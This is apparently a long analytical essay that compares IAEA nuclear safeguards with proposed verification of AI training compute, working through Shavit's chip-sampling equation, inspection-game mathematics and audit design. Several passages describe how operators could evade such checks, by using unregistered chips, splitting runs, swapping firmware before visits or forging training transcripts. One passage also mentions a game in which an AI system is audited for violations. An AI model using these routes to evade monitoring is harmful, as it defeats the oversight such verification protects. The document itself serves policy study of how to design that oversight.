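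In *Safeguards*, a set of recollections by five of the negotiators, the West German Ungerer (1971) lists the ceiling among the "guarantees against undue interference" that his country and others needed. He thought that without a settlement, a number of countries might never have ratified the treaty. Members of the European Community already had their own inspectors, from Euratom, and expected lighter treatment from the Agency. Japan's main concern was equality. According to the *Background Paper for Australian Delegation to IAEA Safeguards Committee*, it wanted basically similar agreements for everyone, under which the Agency would verify each state's own control system. Euratom nevertheless kept a special arrangement, under which the Agency's inspectors would attend some of Euratom's inspections and make their own only in defined cases (Deutscher Bundestag, 1973).

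*Ready for Negotiation* (IAEA Bulletin, 1971) reports that the committee met 82 times and reached consensus on every difficult point without a vote. Peter Kelly, the British delegate, recalled that the frequency of inspections was one of the problems that had seemed insoluble, and that delegates made more progress in the lounge and nearby restaurants than in the boardroom. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wondered whether more time would have produced a different formulation. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission was more satisfied, and said that the scheme was broadly acceptable while preserving "the basic technical effectiveness of the system". Kratzer explains the formula at greatest length, but he does not derive the 30 or the square root from any probability of detection.

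The treatment of the nuclear powers also shows how much fairness mattered. The United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to inspection so that their competitors would not bear the burden alone. According to an IAEA article, inspecting all of these plants fully would have been inordinately expensive, and the suggestion at the time was to use only a third to a fifth of the normal effort. Inspectors would concentrate on advanced designs and on plants that were sensitive for international competition. A state that already has bombs has little reason to divert fuel from a power station, so these inspections were mainly for the benefit of German and Japanese industry.

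### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in a timely way. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. The time allowed for detection depends on how much work the material still needs before it can be used in a weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Usual time allowed for detection |
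|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more), fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Agency commonly plans for a 90% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of the most sensitive material, and accepts lower odds elsewhere. The time limits set the minimum number of visits. A power reactor's fresh fuel is low-enriched uranium, which requires one inspection a year, but its spent fuel contains plutonium and requires four. If each visit takes two inspectors two days, inspections take 16 person-days a year, less than a third of the ceiling of 50. The technical goals therefore determine how often inspectors visit an ordinary reactor, and the ceiling has little effect.

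The ceiling on inspection time constrains the Agency most at the plants with the most plutonium. Suppose a plant has 1,000 cans with two kilograms of plutonium in each, and a thief needs four cans for one significant quantity. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four missing or emptied cans, inspectors have to check about 440. If they do this every month, they check about 5,300 cans a year. The ceiling for 2,000 kilograms is about 1,340 person-days a year, so each inspector has to check about four cans a day. If the plant grows to 4,000 cans, the thief still needs only four, and the inspectors have to check four times as many. But the ceiling only doubles, because it rises with the square root of the amount of plutonium, so each inspector has to check about eight cans a day.

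An inspectorate can instead start from its goals and work out the effort they require. Pacific Northwest Laboratory did this for the Agency with a computer model that relates proposed safeguards criteria to their effectiveness and to the inspection effort they would need. Governments can then at least see how much more effort a stricter goal would require. But the rules for such calculations could be negotiable too. The European Commission's (1979) paper on Britain's agreement describes "Rules and Methods" for calculating inspection effort that were completely different from those for the Community's seven members without nuclear weapons.

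### Are the quantities too large and the times too long?

The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium, two less than the Agency's significant quantity of eight. In the 1990s, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council in the United States argued that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about one kilogram, and that the Agency should lower its threshold to match. The Agency answers that its figure is for planning and allows for the plutonium lost in converting it to metal and shaping it, so a bomb need not contain the full eight kilograms.

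This is a fair reply about the Nagasaki bomb, since a beginner might well need eight kilograms to end up with six. It doesn't answer Cochran and Paine, who had more capable designers in mind. But their threshold would require much more inspection. In the plant with 1,000 cans, a thief would need only one, and inspectors would have to check 900 to have a 90% chance of noticing the theft.

In plants that dissolve spent fuel to extract plutonium, measurement error matters more than whether a significant quantity is set at one kilogram or eight. The plutonium flows through tanks and pipes and can't be counted, so operators compare what went in with what came out and what is left. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", and some is normal because no measurement is exact. For a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1% in the balance is 80 kilograms.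 An inspector who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm then has a 90% chance of detecting a loss only if it exceeds about 230 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities of eight kilograms. More frequent balances and better instruments reduce this figure, but inspectors also have to watch the process.

The time limits are open to a similar objection. The Agency estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes on the order of 7 to 10 days, but it allows a month for detection. It replies that the limits correspond to these conversion times only in order of magnitude. In the worst case, the Agency could discover a theft only after the bomb exists, too late for a diplomatic response. Supporters of the system have usually defended it as a deterrent. In the 1971 recollections published with Ungerer's, Imai wrote that safeguards should "detect and thereby deter", and that they were not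 meant to catch a diversion in progress. This argument is more persuasive for a state that fears exposure at any time than for one that only needs to keep its secret until it has a weapon.

### Letting instruments watch between visits

Kratzer expected in 1971 that seals and tamper-proof instruments would reduce the need for personal inspection. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model agreement already allowed for them, though a state had to agree before the Agency installed any. Under the agreement, inspection at the larger plants should be no more intensive than is needed to maintain "continuity of knowledge" of the material. Seals and instruments can replace visits because they help maintain that continuity. If inspectors measured a container in January and can show in February that nobody has touched it, they don't have to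 measure it again.

The simplest seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Inspectors record the random scratches inside the cap before using it, so that they can recognise a substitute. Newer seals use a loop of optical fibre and log the time of every opening. If the plant keeps its 1,000 cans in ten locked rooms, inspectors can measure a sufficient sample, seal the doors, and then check ten seals each month instead of 440 cans. The drawback is that if a seal is broken, they have to measure the contents of that room again.

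Seals don't work where people have to move the material. At a reactor, cameras over the spent fuel pool take pictures every few minutes, often enough that nobody could load and remove a heavy transport cask between them. Unattended radiation detectors can count fuel as it leaves the core of a reactor that refuels while running. Inspectors originally had to collect the recordings in person. Instruments can now send encrypted data to the Agency remotely, which also lets it see that a camera has failed without waiting for the next visit. Somebody still has to service the equipment, and an undetected fault at the wrong moment would leave a permanent gap in the record.

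Imai made the statistical case for this in 1971, writing that occasional human observations might not be the most reliable input to the system. An inspector who comes four times a year sees the pool on perhaps eight days, while the camera records it every day. But the camera cannot ask an engineer why a pipe leads through the wall, or look into a building that the state has never declared.

### Integrated safeguards and random visits

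After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had secretly been working on a bomb while the Agency regularly inspected its declared plants. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, treats this as the worst kind of failure in the record: a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. More visits to the declared plants would have made little difference. In 1997 the Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which states declare much more of their nuclear activity and give inspectors wider access. By then, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had warned that member states were supporting a broader role for the Agency without funding it, and that other safeguards would suffer as a result.

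Integrated safeguards were partly a way to relieve this shortage. They combine the old checks with those of the protocol, and they began in Australia in 2001 and in Japan in 2004. A state needs a reprocessing plant to get plutonium out of spent fuel. If the Agency has examined the whole country and concluded that there is no secret plant, detecting stolen spent fuel is much less urgent, and the Agency can take up to a year to do it. Three of the four yearly visits to each reactor then lose their original purpose, and the Agency can replace them with a smaller number of random visits.

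In a country with 20 reactors, four visits a year to each make 80 visits. If inspectors instead visit each reactor once a year for the annual inventory and make ten surprise visits to reactors chosen at random, they make 30, a cut of more than 60%. How this affects the chance of detection depends on the violation. An operator who does something forbidden for a month, and can clear up afterwards, is safe under the old schedule because he knows when the inspectors are coming. Under the new one, the chance that he gets a surprise visit in that month is about 4%. If he removes fuel for good, however, inspectors would discover this within three months under the old schedule, but might take a year under the new one unless a camera records the removal.

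The cut in visits depends on the cameras, and on the Agency being right that there is no hidden plant. It also depends on relaxing a goal, much as the Kennedy administration made a small quota of inspections easier to defend by aiming to catch a series of tests rather than a single one.

The model agreement of 1971 already let the Agency make some of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. But it also required the Agency to tell the state, whenever practicable, the general periods in which to expect inspectors. Announced routine visits require at least 24 hours' notice at sealed stores and non-reactor plants that hold plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. The state also has to accept each inspector in advance and issue any required visa. A visit can surprise an operator only if the state has made these arrangements beforehand,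 so short-notice inspection depends on the state's cooperation.

### Judging the state as a whole

The Agency now draws a conclusion about each country roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a conference paper (Krawec, 2026), describes the three streams of information the Agency compares: what the state reports, what inspectors and instruments collect, and everything else, such as news, scientific articles and information from other governments. A database automatically adds new public material twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. If a state reports no research on plutonium chemistry but its universities publish papers on the subject, someone at the Agency will ask about the discrepancy.

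Under the state-level approach, analysts plan inspections by working out how a particular country could obtain material for a bomb, for instance by diverting spent fuel or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how quickly the country could follow each route and direct the checks at the most plausible ones. Two countries with identical reactors can therefore receive different numbers of visits.

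Russia led the opposition to this from 2012, and several other states shared its concerns. They objected that the Agency's judgements could become subjective, that hostile governments could influence those judgements by supplying intelligence, and that the Agency had no mandate to treat states unequally. The Agency replied that it follows the same procedure everywhere and considers only objective facts about a state, such as its fuel cycle and technical capabilities. In the 1960s, however, a Soviet delegate had objected to a purely mechanical approach to inspection because the frequency of visits was a political question as well as a technical one.

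The objection still has merit. Japan and West Germany accepted the 1971 agreement because they expected equal treatment, and a formula that anyone can calculate gives some protection against inspectors who have prejudged a country. But Iraq's declared plants would have passed almost any formula. An agency that wants to find secret plants has to judge which countries to inspect more closely.

### What writers on AI take from safeguards

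Baker asks whether nuclear experience suggests that a treaty on large training runs is feasible, and is cautiously optimistic. He envisages mechanisms built into AI chips, with inspectors who check that the chips are present and that nobody has tampered with them. By his rough calculations, the direct costs of inspection would be about the same as those states accept for nuclear safeguards, or lower. This assumes that rules cover only computing-intensive work in data centres, that ordinary consumer chips cannot be used to evade them, and that engineers develop privacy-preserving, tamper-resistant chip mechanisms.

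He argues from history that strong systems grew out of weak ones. Safeguards covered research reactors before they covered whole countries, so he recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI, with gaps that governments can close quickly when they want to. But the history of the ceiling suggests that states that agree to a weak system may also write its limits into the text, since the model agreement still contains the numbers from 1971.

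Baker also reports that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but he counts only a few known attempts to seriously violate them, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the Agency's tools. She considers a public database of open sources the most feasible, since independent researchers could build one without permission. Voluntary reporting by developers comes next. She rates inventories of data centre hardware as hardly feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand them. For an auditor, the order of usefulness is the reverse. By her own account, the Agency's method works because it compares open sources with declarations and inspectors' measurements. Until developers had to submit inventories, an auditor would have little to check against a database of news reports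 and chip shipments.

Some differences between plutonium and computation would remain even with a strong international body. The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at eight kilograms for about half a century because the physics of a bomb does not change. The amount of training compute that makes a model dangerous falls as algorithms improve, and Baker accepts that any threshold would need regular updating. Stolen plutonium is missing from its container, but a model's parameters can be copied without removing the original. An operator with 24 hours' warning of an inspection cannot easily restore plutonium that has left the building, but he can stop a forbidden training run in minutes and switch the chips to permitted work.

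The largest difference between accounting for nuclear material and accounting for computation is that nuclear material persists. Plutonium that an operator failed to declare last year still exists somewhere, and inspectors who arrive late may find it or measure the shortfall. Computation leaves no such stock, so if no meter or log recorded what a chip did last March, an inspector who examines the chip today may find it in perfect order and learn nothing about what it computed then.

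## Calculating how many chips to sample and how many visits to make

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for chips to record what they compute, and calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine to find a forbidden training run. The calculation is mainly about the number of chips. When to visit is studied in an older branch of mathematics, inspection games, which began with the dispute over the test ban quota.

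### A record on every chip

A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers spread its parameters, or weights, over many chips, and each chip always holds the latest version of its share. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, briefly pauses the chip at random times and copies that share. The operator keeps the copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short string that practically no other data would produce, and stores the hash where the operator cannot change it. The times have to be random because an operator who knew them could load harmless weights just beforehand.

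Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. They check each chip's serial number against the register to make sure the operator has not sold or replaced it, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features, but usually has to damage it in ways that are very hard to hide. An operator who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chosen servers to a neutral site.

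A hash alone reveals nothing about the training run, so the operator has to account for the hash with a training transcript. The transcript contains the settings, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. Inspectors pick a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint but not identical, because of small random differences between machines. Inspectors do this on a sealed cluster that both sides trust. The operator first hands over only hashes of the transcript and later loads the real data into the cluster, which reports whether the checks succeeded. Inspectors can then run further programs there to check whether the training broke a rule.

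The design's greatest weakness is that an operator might forge the transcript. The method of repeating short segments comes from "proof of learning", which was developed to let a model's owner prove they had trained it, and researchers have since found ways to fool the original version. Shavit needs something stronger, because his operator knows the true history of the run and might spend more on the forgery than on the training. He leaves this as an open problem, but one of his suggestions is that operators commit to their settings and data before the run starts, when nobody can know which weights the firmware will record. It is unclear how to do that for reinforcement learning, where the model generates data during training by attempting tasks. Examining more chips would not prevent forgery, since a method that passes the test for one chip would probably pass it for all of them.

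### The equation

Equation 1 in Shavit's paper gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors have to examine in each round of checks:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)))] × (T_m / T)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The last column of the table has the values for a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP that an operator with 100,000 chips spreads over a year.

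| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of the run in FLOP | 1.27 × 10^26 |
| a | FLOP that one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 365 |
| C | Number of chips the operator owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Days between rounds of checks | 30 |

The value of a is for NVIDIA's H100, which peaks at 10^15 operations a second. One H100 would need 1.47 million days for this run, so finishing within a year takes about 4,030 H100s, or 4% of the operator's stock. The expression 1 − e^(−f × T_m) is the chance that a chip records at least one snapshot in 30 days of training, which is 95% if it records one every ten days on average. A chip picked at random therefore has about a 3.8% chance of revealing the run, and checking 59 chips gives a 90% chance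 of finding it. The factor T_m / T spreads these checks over the year, or about five chips every 30 days.

Shavit assumes that the operator runs every chip at peak speed, which makes the estimate cautious. At 40% of peak, the run would occupy about 10,000 chips, and 23 checks a year would be enough.

Shavit promises detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from early in a run can't prove a violation. The operator could have stopped before reaching the forbidden size. H is the computation done after the operator crosses the threshold. Inspectors who want to catch smaller excesses have to set the threshold lower.

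Inspectors also reach the 90% chance of detection only after a full year of sampling. T_m is the longest delay after the end of the run, so the model may already exist by then. With five chips a month, the chance that they have found the run is about 44% after three months and 68% after six. To catch an operator before the run is complete, Shavit suggests setting the threshold at a fraction of the forbidden size and sampling continuously.

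### What more frequent snapshots are worth

The logging rate matters most when inspectors come often. If they visit every seven days, a chip that records a snapshot every ten days has only a 50% chance of having recorded one since the last visit.

| Days between rounds | Snapshots per chip per day | Chance of a snapshot in one interval | Checks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 95% | 59 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 50% | 112 |
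| 7 | 1 | 99.9% | 56 |

According to the equation, moving from monthly to weekly rounds nearly doubles the number of checks. But if the chips also record a snapshot every day, weekly rounds need no more checks than monthly rounds did without daily snapshots.

However, the figure of 112 is too high for a run that lasts a year. Shavit assumes that every chip has been training for only one interval, but hashes stay on the chip, and a chip that has worked on the run for ten weeks has almost certainly recorded at least one. If inspectors can also use the older hashes, about 57 checks spread over weekly rounds give a 90% chance by the end of the year, even at the slower logging rate.

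Frequent snapshots help more when inspectors want to catch the run in its first week, when the chips have had little time to record anything. For a 90% chance of catching it by the end of that week, inspectors have to examine 112 chips at the slower snapshot rate or 56 at the faster one. Because they don't know which week that will be, they have to examine this many chips every week, which comes to about 5,900 checks a year at the slower rate and 2,900 at the faster one.

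Snapshots can slow a training run, because the other chips may have to wait while one of them records. A run on 4,030 chips would stop about 400 times a day at the slower rate and 4,030 times at the faster one. If each stop held up the whole run for one second, the run would lose 0.5% of its time at the slower rate and nearly 5% at the faster one. On 100,000 chips, even the slower rate would take up more than a tenth of the day, so the design needs a way to take snapshots without stopping the rest of the run. Shavit recommends the lowest rate that still leaves reliable evidence on the chips.

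### From one company to the whole world

Shavit applies the equation to three real language models (OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM) and to projections of Chinchilla's design to 280 billion, one trillion and ten trillion parameters. All the figures are for a 90% chance of detection, checks every 30 days, and a snapshot every 10 days.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in a year | Checks a year, 1,000 chips | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
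|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1,330,000 |
| PaLM | 2.56 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, one trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla, ten trillion | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

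A dash means the operator does not own enough chips to finish the run in a year. The figure of 60 is the 59 from the worked example, rounded up.

The number of checks needed grows with the stock of chips because the violation here is a fixed amount of computation, much as it does for inspectors looking for four missing cans of plutonium in a growing store. If the violation were a fixed share of the chips, as in the simple sampling formula, the number of checks would hardly depend on the size of the site. Finding a training run of GPT-3's size requires examining almost a quarter of all the chips every year. For the largest runs, a few dozen checks are enough in any stock that could carry them out.

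For an international inspectorate, Shavit imagines 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. That was more than five times the world's stock in 2022. Finding a training run of about 10^25 FLOP among them would take roughly 232,000 chip checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or four to five each working day, that requires about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, since nobody had done this work, and it is most plausible if operators bring the chips to a central place. The 232 inspectors do not include the specialists who would check the transcripts.

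Hardware in 2026 changes these results considerably. A rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system holds 72 processors and uses about 210 kilowatts, so a site that supplied one gigawatt to these racks would hold around 340,000 processors. Suppose each performs 3 × 10^15 operations a second, as in Shavit's projection. Finding a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP among them would take about 610 checks a year, ten times as many as in the worked example. If the threshold is 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the figure Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024, it would take about 77 checks a year.

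The speed of a training run is a bigger problem than the number of checks. Running at 40% of peak, the whole site could finish the smaller run in less than four days. Inspectors who came at the end of the month would almost certainly discover it, because about 30% of the chips would hold a snapshot, but by then the operator would have had the model for weeks.

The number of inspectors needed for the world's chips likewise rises with the chips' total speed and falls with the size of the training run the inspectors are looking for. If the world's computing capacity were ten times what Shavit assumed, enforcing the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would bring the number back to 232.

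The scheme is a proposal, and only parts of it exist. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to build Caliptra, an openly documented security component, into their chips. Caliptra could help prove what firmware a chip is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspection as deployable today, although it is labour-intensive and leaves gaps between visits. It also repeats the judgement of Brundage and colleagues that the strictest form of audit is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That form would add attestation, destructive tests of sample chips and a continuous search for deception.

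### Unregistered chips, divided runs and cheaper training

Random sampling works only if the register is complete. When Shavit wrote, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of suitable chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. If the operator in the worked example has 3,000 unregistered chips, only about 1,030 of the 4,030 he needs are on the register. The same 59 checks then have a 44% chance of catching him instead of 90%, and they have no chance if all 4,030 are unregistered.

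Registration would have to begin in the factories. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make the required chips in 2023, so a group of governments could count the output and record each chip's owner from then on. Sampling would help keep the register accurate, because an operator who has secretly sold a chip cannot show it to inspectors when they ask for it.

Some registered chips would also escape the checks, because firmware cannot easily distinguish training a neural network from running a climate simulation. Shavit accepts that for now the operator would have to exempt some chips from logging, so inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the operator lets them monitor.

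*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an operator might also divide a run among many small data centres. The equation stays the same as long as all the chips are on the register, because inspectors draw serial numbers, and 4,030 chips are as likely to come up in forty buildings as in one. But the inspectors have to travel more, and governments would like to exempt small sites. The same paper warns that advances in distributed training may make it difficult to exempt even sites with hundreds or a few thousand chips.

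Detection is harder if several companies share the work. Suppose ten companies, each with 100,000 chips, each do a tenth of the run. An inspectorate that makes 59 checks at only one of them has a 20% chance of finding the run. If it makes 59 checks at every company, the chance returns to about 90%, since any one of the 590 checks can expose the shared run. Shavit therefore recommends treating all owners as one, though he expects the larger number of checks to be practical only for the biggest runs.

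Using fewer chips for longer does little to help an operator avoid detection. Each round is then less likely to sample one of the run's chips, but there are more rounds, and Shavit finds that even stretching a run to a hundred times its length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time increases the chance of detection, because the same number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

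The most lasting problem is that training a model of a given capability takes fewer chips over time. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, the worked example requires about 600 checks instead of 59. If chips also become three times as fast, it requires about 1,800. Shavit replies that the runs of greatest concern may be those at the frontier, which will remain large. That is reasonable if the purpose is to give society time to adjust to new capabilities, but much less reassuring if a particular capability, such as designing a pathogen, stays dangerous after it can be trained on few chips. The method also does not cover consumer graphics cards.

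States may also refuse to trust the chips' records, even if the sampling calculations are sound. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes two alternatives: states could let rivals see everything that runs on their chips, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they have no power. Inspectors can easily verify that a chip is off, but its owner loses all the income from permitted uses.

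### An inspector with fewer visits than months

Shavit's equation gives the number of chips to examine, but it does not account for an operator who watches the inspectors' visits and chooses when to cheat accordingly. Dresher (1962) analysed that contest in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research institute RAND. His examples were inspecting items from an assembly line under a limit on weapons production and inspecting seismic events under a test ban.

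The simplest version has n periods, say months, and m visits. The violator wants to break the rules in one month of his choice. He sees every visit and knows how many are left. A visit in the month of the violation always catches him, and a visit in any other month reveals nothing. The inspector's payoff is +1 for catching the violator, −1 for missing him and 0 if there is no violation. The violator's payoff is the opposite.

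Let v(n, m) be the inspector's average result when both play as well as they can. If no visits are left, the violator acts freely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If there is a visit for every remaining month, he does nothing, so v(n, n) = 0. In all other cases, the result depends on what the two do in the current month:

| | No violation this month | Violation this month |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
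| No visit | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The inspector visits with a probability x. If x is too low, the violator acts at once, and if it is too high, he waits for the inspector to use up the visits. The best x is the one that makes violating and waiting equally attractive:

x × v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − x) × v(n − 1, m) = x − (1 − x)

Solving this for x and putting the answer back gives the recursion, which allows anyone to calculate each value from the values for one month fewer:

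v(n, m) = [v(n − 1, m − 1) + v(n − 1, m)] / [2 + v(n − 1, m) − v(n − 1, m − 1)]

With two months and one visit, the values on the right-hand side are v(1, 0) = −1 and v(1, 1) = 0, so v(2, 1) = −1/3. The inspector should visit in the first month with probability one third.

There is also a direct formula. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i months out of n, which has nothing to do with the number of chips above. Then

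v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

To check the formula, call the sum in the denominator S(n, m) and let the inspector visit with probability S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m). If the violator waits, the average result is −[C(n − 2, m − 1) + C(n − 2, m)] / S(n, m). If he acts, it is [S(n − 1, m − 1) − S(n − 1, m)] / S(n, m). Each entry in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, so both expressions equal −C(n − 1, m) / S(n, m), which matches the formula. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves a more general version.

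| Visits in 12 months | Value for the inspector | Chance of a visit in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | −0.42 | 29% |
| 6 | −0.18 | 41% |
| 11 | −0.0002 | 50% |

A value of −1 means that the violator always succeeds, and a value near 0 means that he gains almost nothing on average. With four visits a year he keeps a considerable advantage, but with six it is much smaller.

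### Why the dates have to be unpredictable

These values depend on the violator not knowing the dates. If the inspector announces visits for every month except August, the violator acts in August and the value is −1, the same as with no visits. The same eleven visits make the violation almost worthless if the free month is chosen at random.

The best schedule is almost uniform. An inspector with one visit a year should come in each month from January to November with a probability of 1/13, and in December with a probability of 2/13. December gets a higher probability because after a visit in any earlier month, the violator knows that no more inspections are coming that year and can exploit the remaining months.

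The best time to inspect also depends on what happens after a violator is caught. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a company with twenty truckloads of toxic waste and twenty days in which to dump them in a river, while the inspector can watch on only one day. Legal disposal costs 0.5 a load. If the company is caught dumping a load, it pays a fine of 1 and can then continue. In this game, the inspector should use the visit on the first day with a probability of 1/2. In the game that ends with the first catch, where the gain and penalty are equal, the probability is 1/21. A treaty violation is closer to the second case, because a state caught by other governments would face much tighter supervision.

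Von Stengel showed that the inspector can choose the best visiting schedule without knowing how many violations the other side is planning, provided that the penalty at each stage is proportional to the gain. This holds even if the violations differ in value, as when a violator steals material in several small thefts and the last is worth the most because it completes a bomb. The inspector's expected loss still depends on how many violations are possible. With four visits in twelve months, it doubles from 0.42 to 0.84 if the violator can act up to three times and each success is worth the same.

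Part of the violator's advantage comes from the quota, because he can count the visits and wait for the last one. Von Stengel mentions that a treaty could instead fix an average frequency and let a public random device choose the dates. If the parties draw lots each month with a one in three chance of a visit, there are still four visits a year on average, but the violator never reaches a safe period. The inspector's worst result improves from −0.42 to −0.33. With a chance of one half, or six visits a year on average, it improves from −0.18 to zero. However, the number of visits would vary, and with a chance of one half the host would have to accept nine or more in about 7% of years. A government that insists on a ceiling may not agree to that.

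The inspector also gains by announcing the odds of a visit in advance and committing to them. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. If both sides regard a discovered violation as worse than no violation, an inspector who hasn't committed is tempted to skip visits whenever the other side seems to be complying. With binding odds, the violator's best response in the model is to comply while any visits remain and violate only if they run out early. With four visits a year and an equal gain and penalty, they run out early in 42% of years.

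Auditors can combine targeted selection with random sampling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether a developer's staff still understand the research that AI systems do for them. Auditors would have a limited number of audits in each period and wide discretion over what to examine. They would choose some cases because automated measures suggest that no human has reviewed the work, and others at random. The random cases would help auditors follow trends and would also prevent a developer from learning how to avoid being flagged.

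Surprise matters for Shavit's scheme too, because an operator who knew when inspectors were coming might run old firmware without logging and install the approved version just before they arrived. Shavit suggests that chips report their firmware remotely before a visit, so that inspectors can notice the switch. If the records are reliable, they remove much of the violator's advantage in Dresher's game, because inspectors can find the evidence on any later visit, not just one in the month of the violation. Inspectors can then choose their dates mainly by how soon they need to find out about a violation.

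### Penalties and careless inspections

So far the violator's penalty for being caught has equalled his gain from succeeding. If the penalty is instead b times the gain, as von Stengel allows, each term C(n, i) in the denominator of the formula for the value is multiplied by b^(m − i).

| Visits in 12 months | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 5 | b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.92 | −0.85 | −0.65 | −0.50 |
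| 4 | −0.67 | −0.42 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 6 | −0.50 | −0.18 | −0.003 | −0.0001 |

With four visits, a penalty of five times the gain removes most of the violator's advantage. A single visit is a weak deterrent even when the penalty is ten times the gain.

The table exaggerates the effect of penalties because it counts the violator's loss as the inspector's gain, although most inspectorates would prefer that there had been no violation. If a discovered violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one, von Stengel's formula gives the inspector a result of −0.82 with four visits, whatever the violator's penalty. The result improves only if the inspector commits to the odds in advance. It is then −0.42 when the penalty equals the violator's gain and −0.06 when the penalty is five times the gain.

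*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which studies a similar game between an AI system that solves tasks and its auditor, calls this the "paradox of penalties". A heavier penalty makes each check a stronger deterrent, so the auditor can save money by checking less often. The violation rate then ends up depending only on the auditor's own costs and benefits. Later researchers have disputed how far the paradox holds when the game is repeated or has more players. For AI audits, the paradox is a reason to fix the frequency or probability of checks in a binding rule before relying on large fines.

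The quality of each inspection also matters. If an inspector who comes in the right month recognises the violation only half the time, the average payoff of such a visit falls from +1 to 0 (the b = 0 column). Six visits at this detection rate have a value of −0.50, which is worse than the −0.42 for four perfect visits.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a related example from data protection, in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit and 69% over three. The book's formula only partly supports its conclusion that the interval between audits matters less than the detection rate within each. Perfect recognition would raise the three-year figure to 78%, about the same as adding a fourth audit with 80% recognition. Examining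 16 controls in each of three audits gives 95%, while six audits of 8 controls, with the same total number of checks, give 90%. Fewer, deeper audits therefore do better here, provided that the company can wait three years to learn of the fault.

### Numbers that come from outside

For both calculations, as for the simple sampling formula, someone has to choose the size of the violation, the deadline and the acceptable risk. Shavit thinks the threshold H should depend on what a model trained with that much computation could do, but acknowledges that researchers cannot yet predict this reliably. In Dresher's game, someone has to decide how much expected gain to leave the violator, and whether catching him within a month is soon enough.

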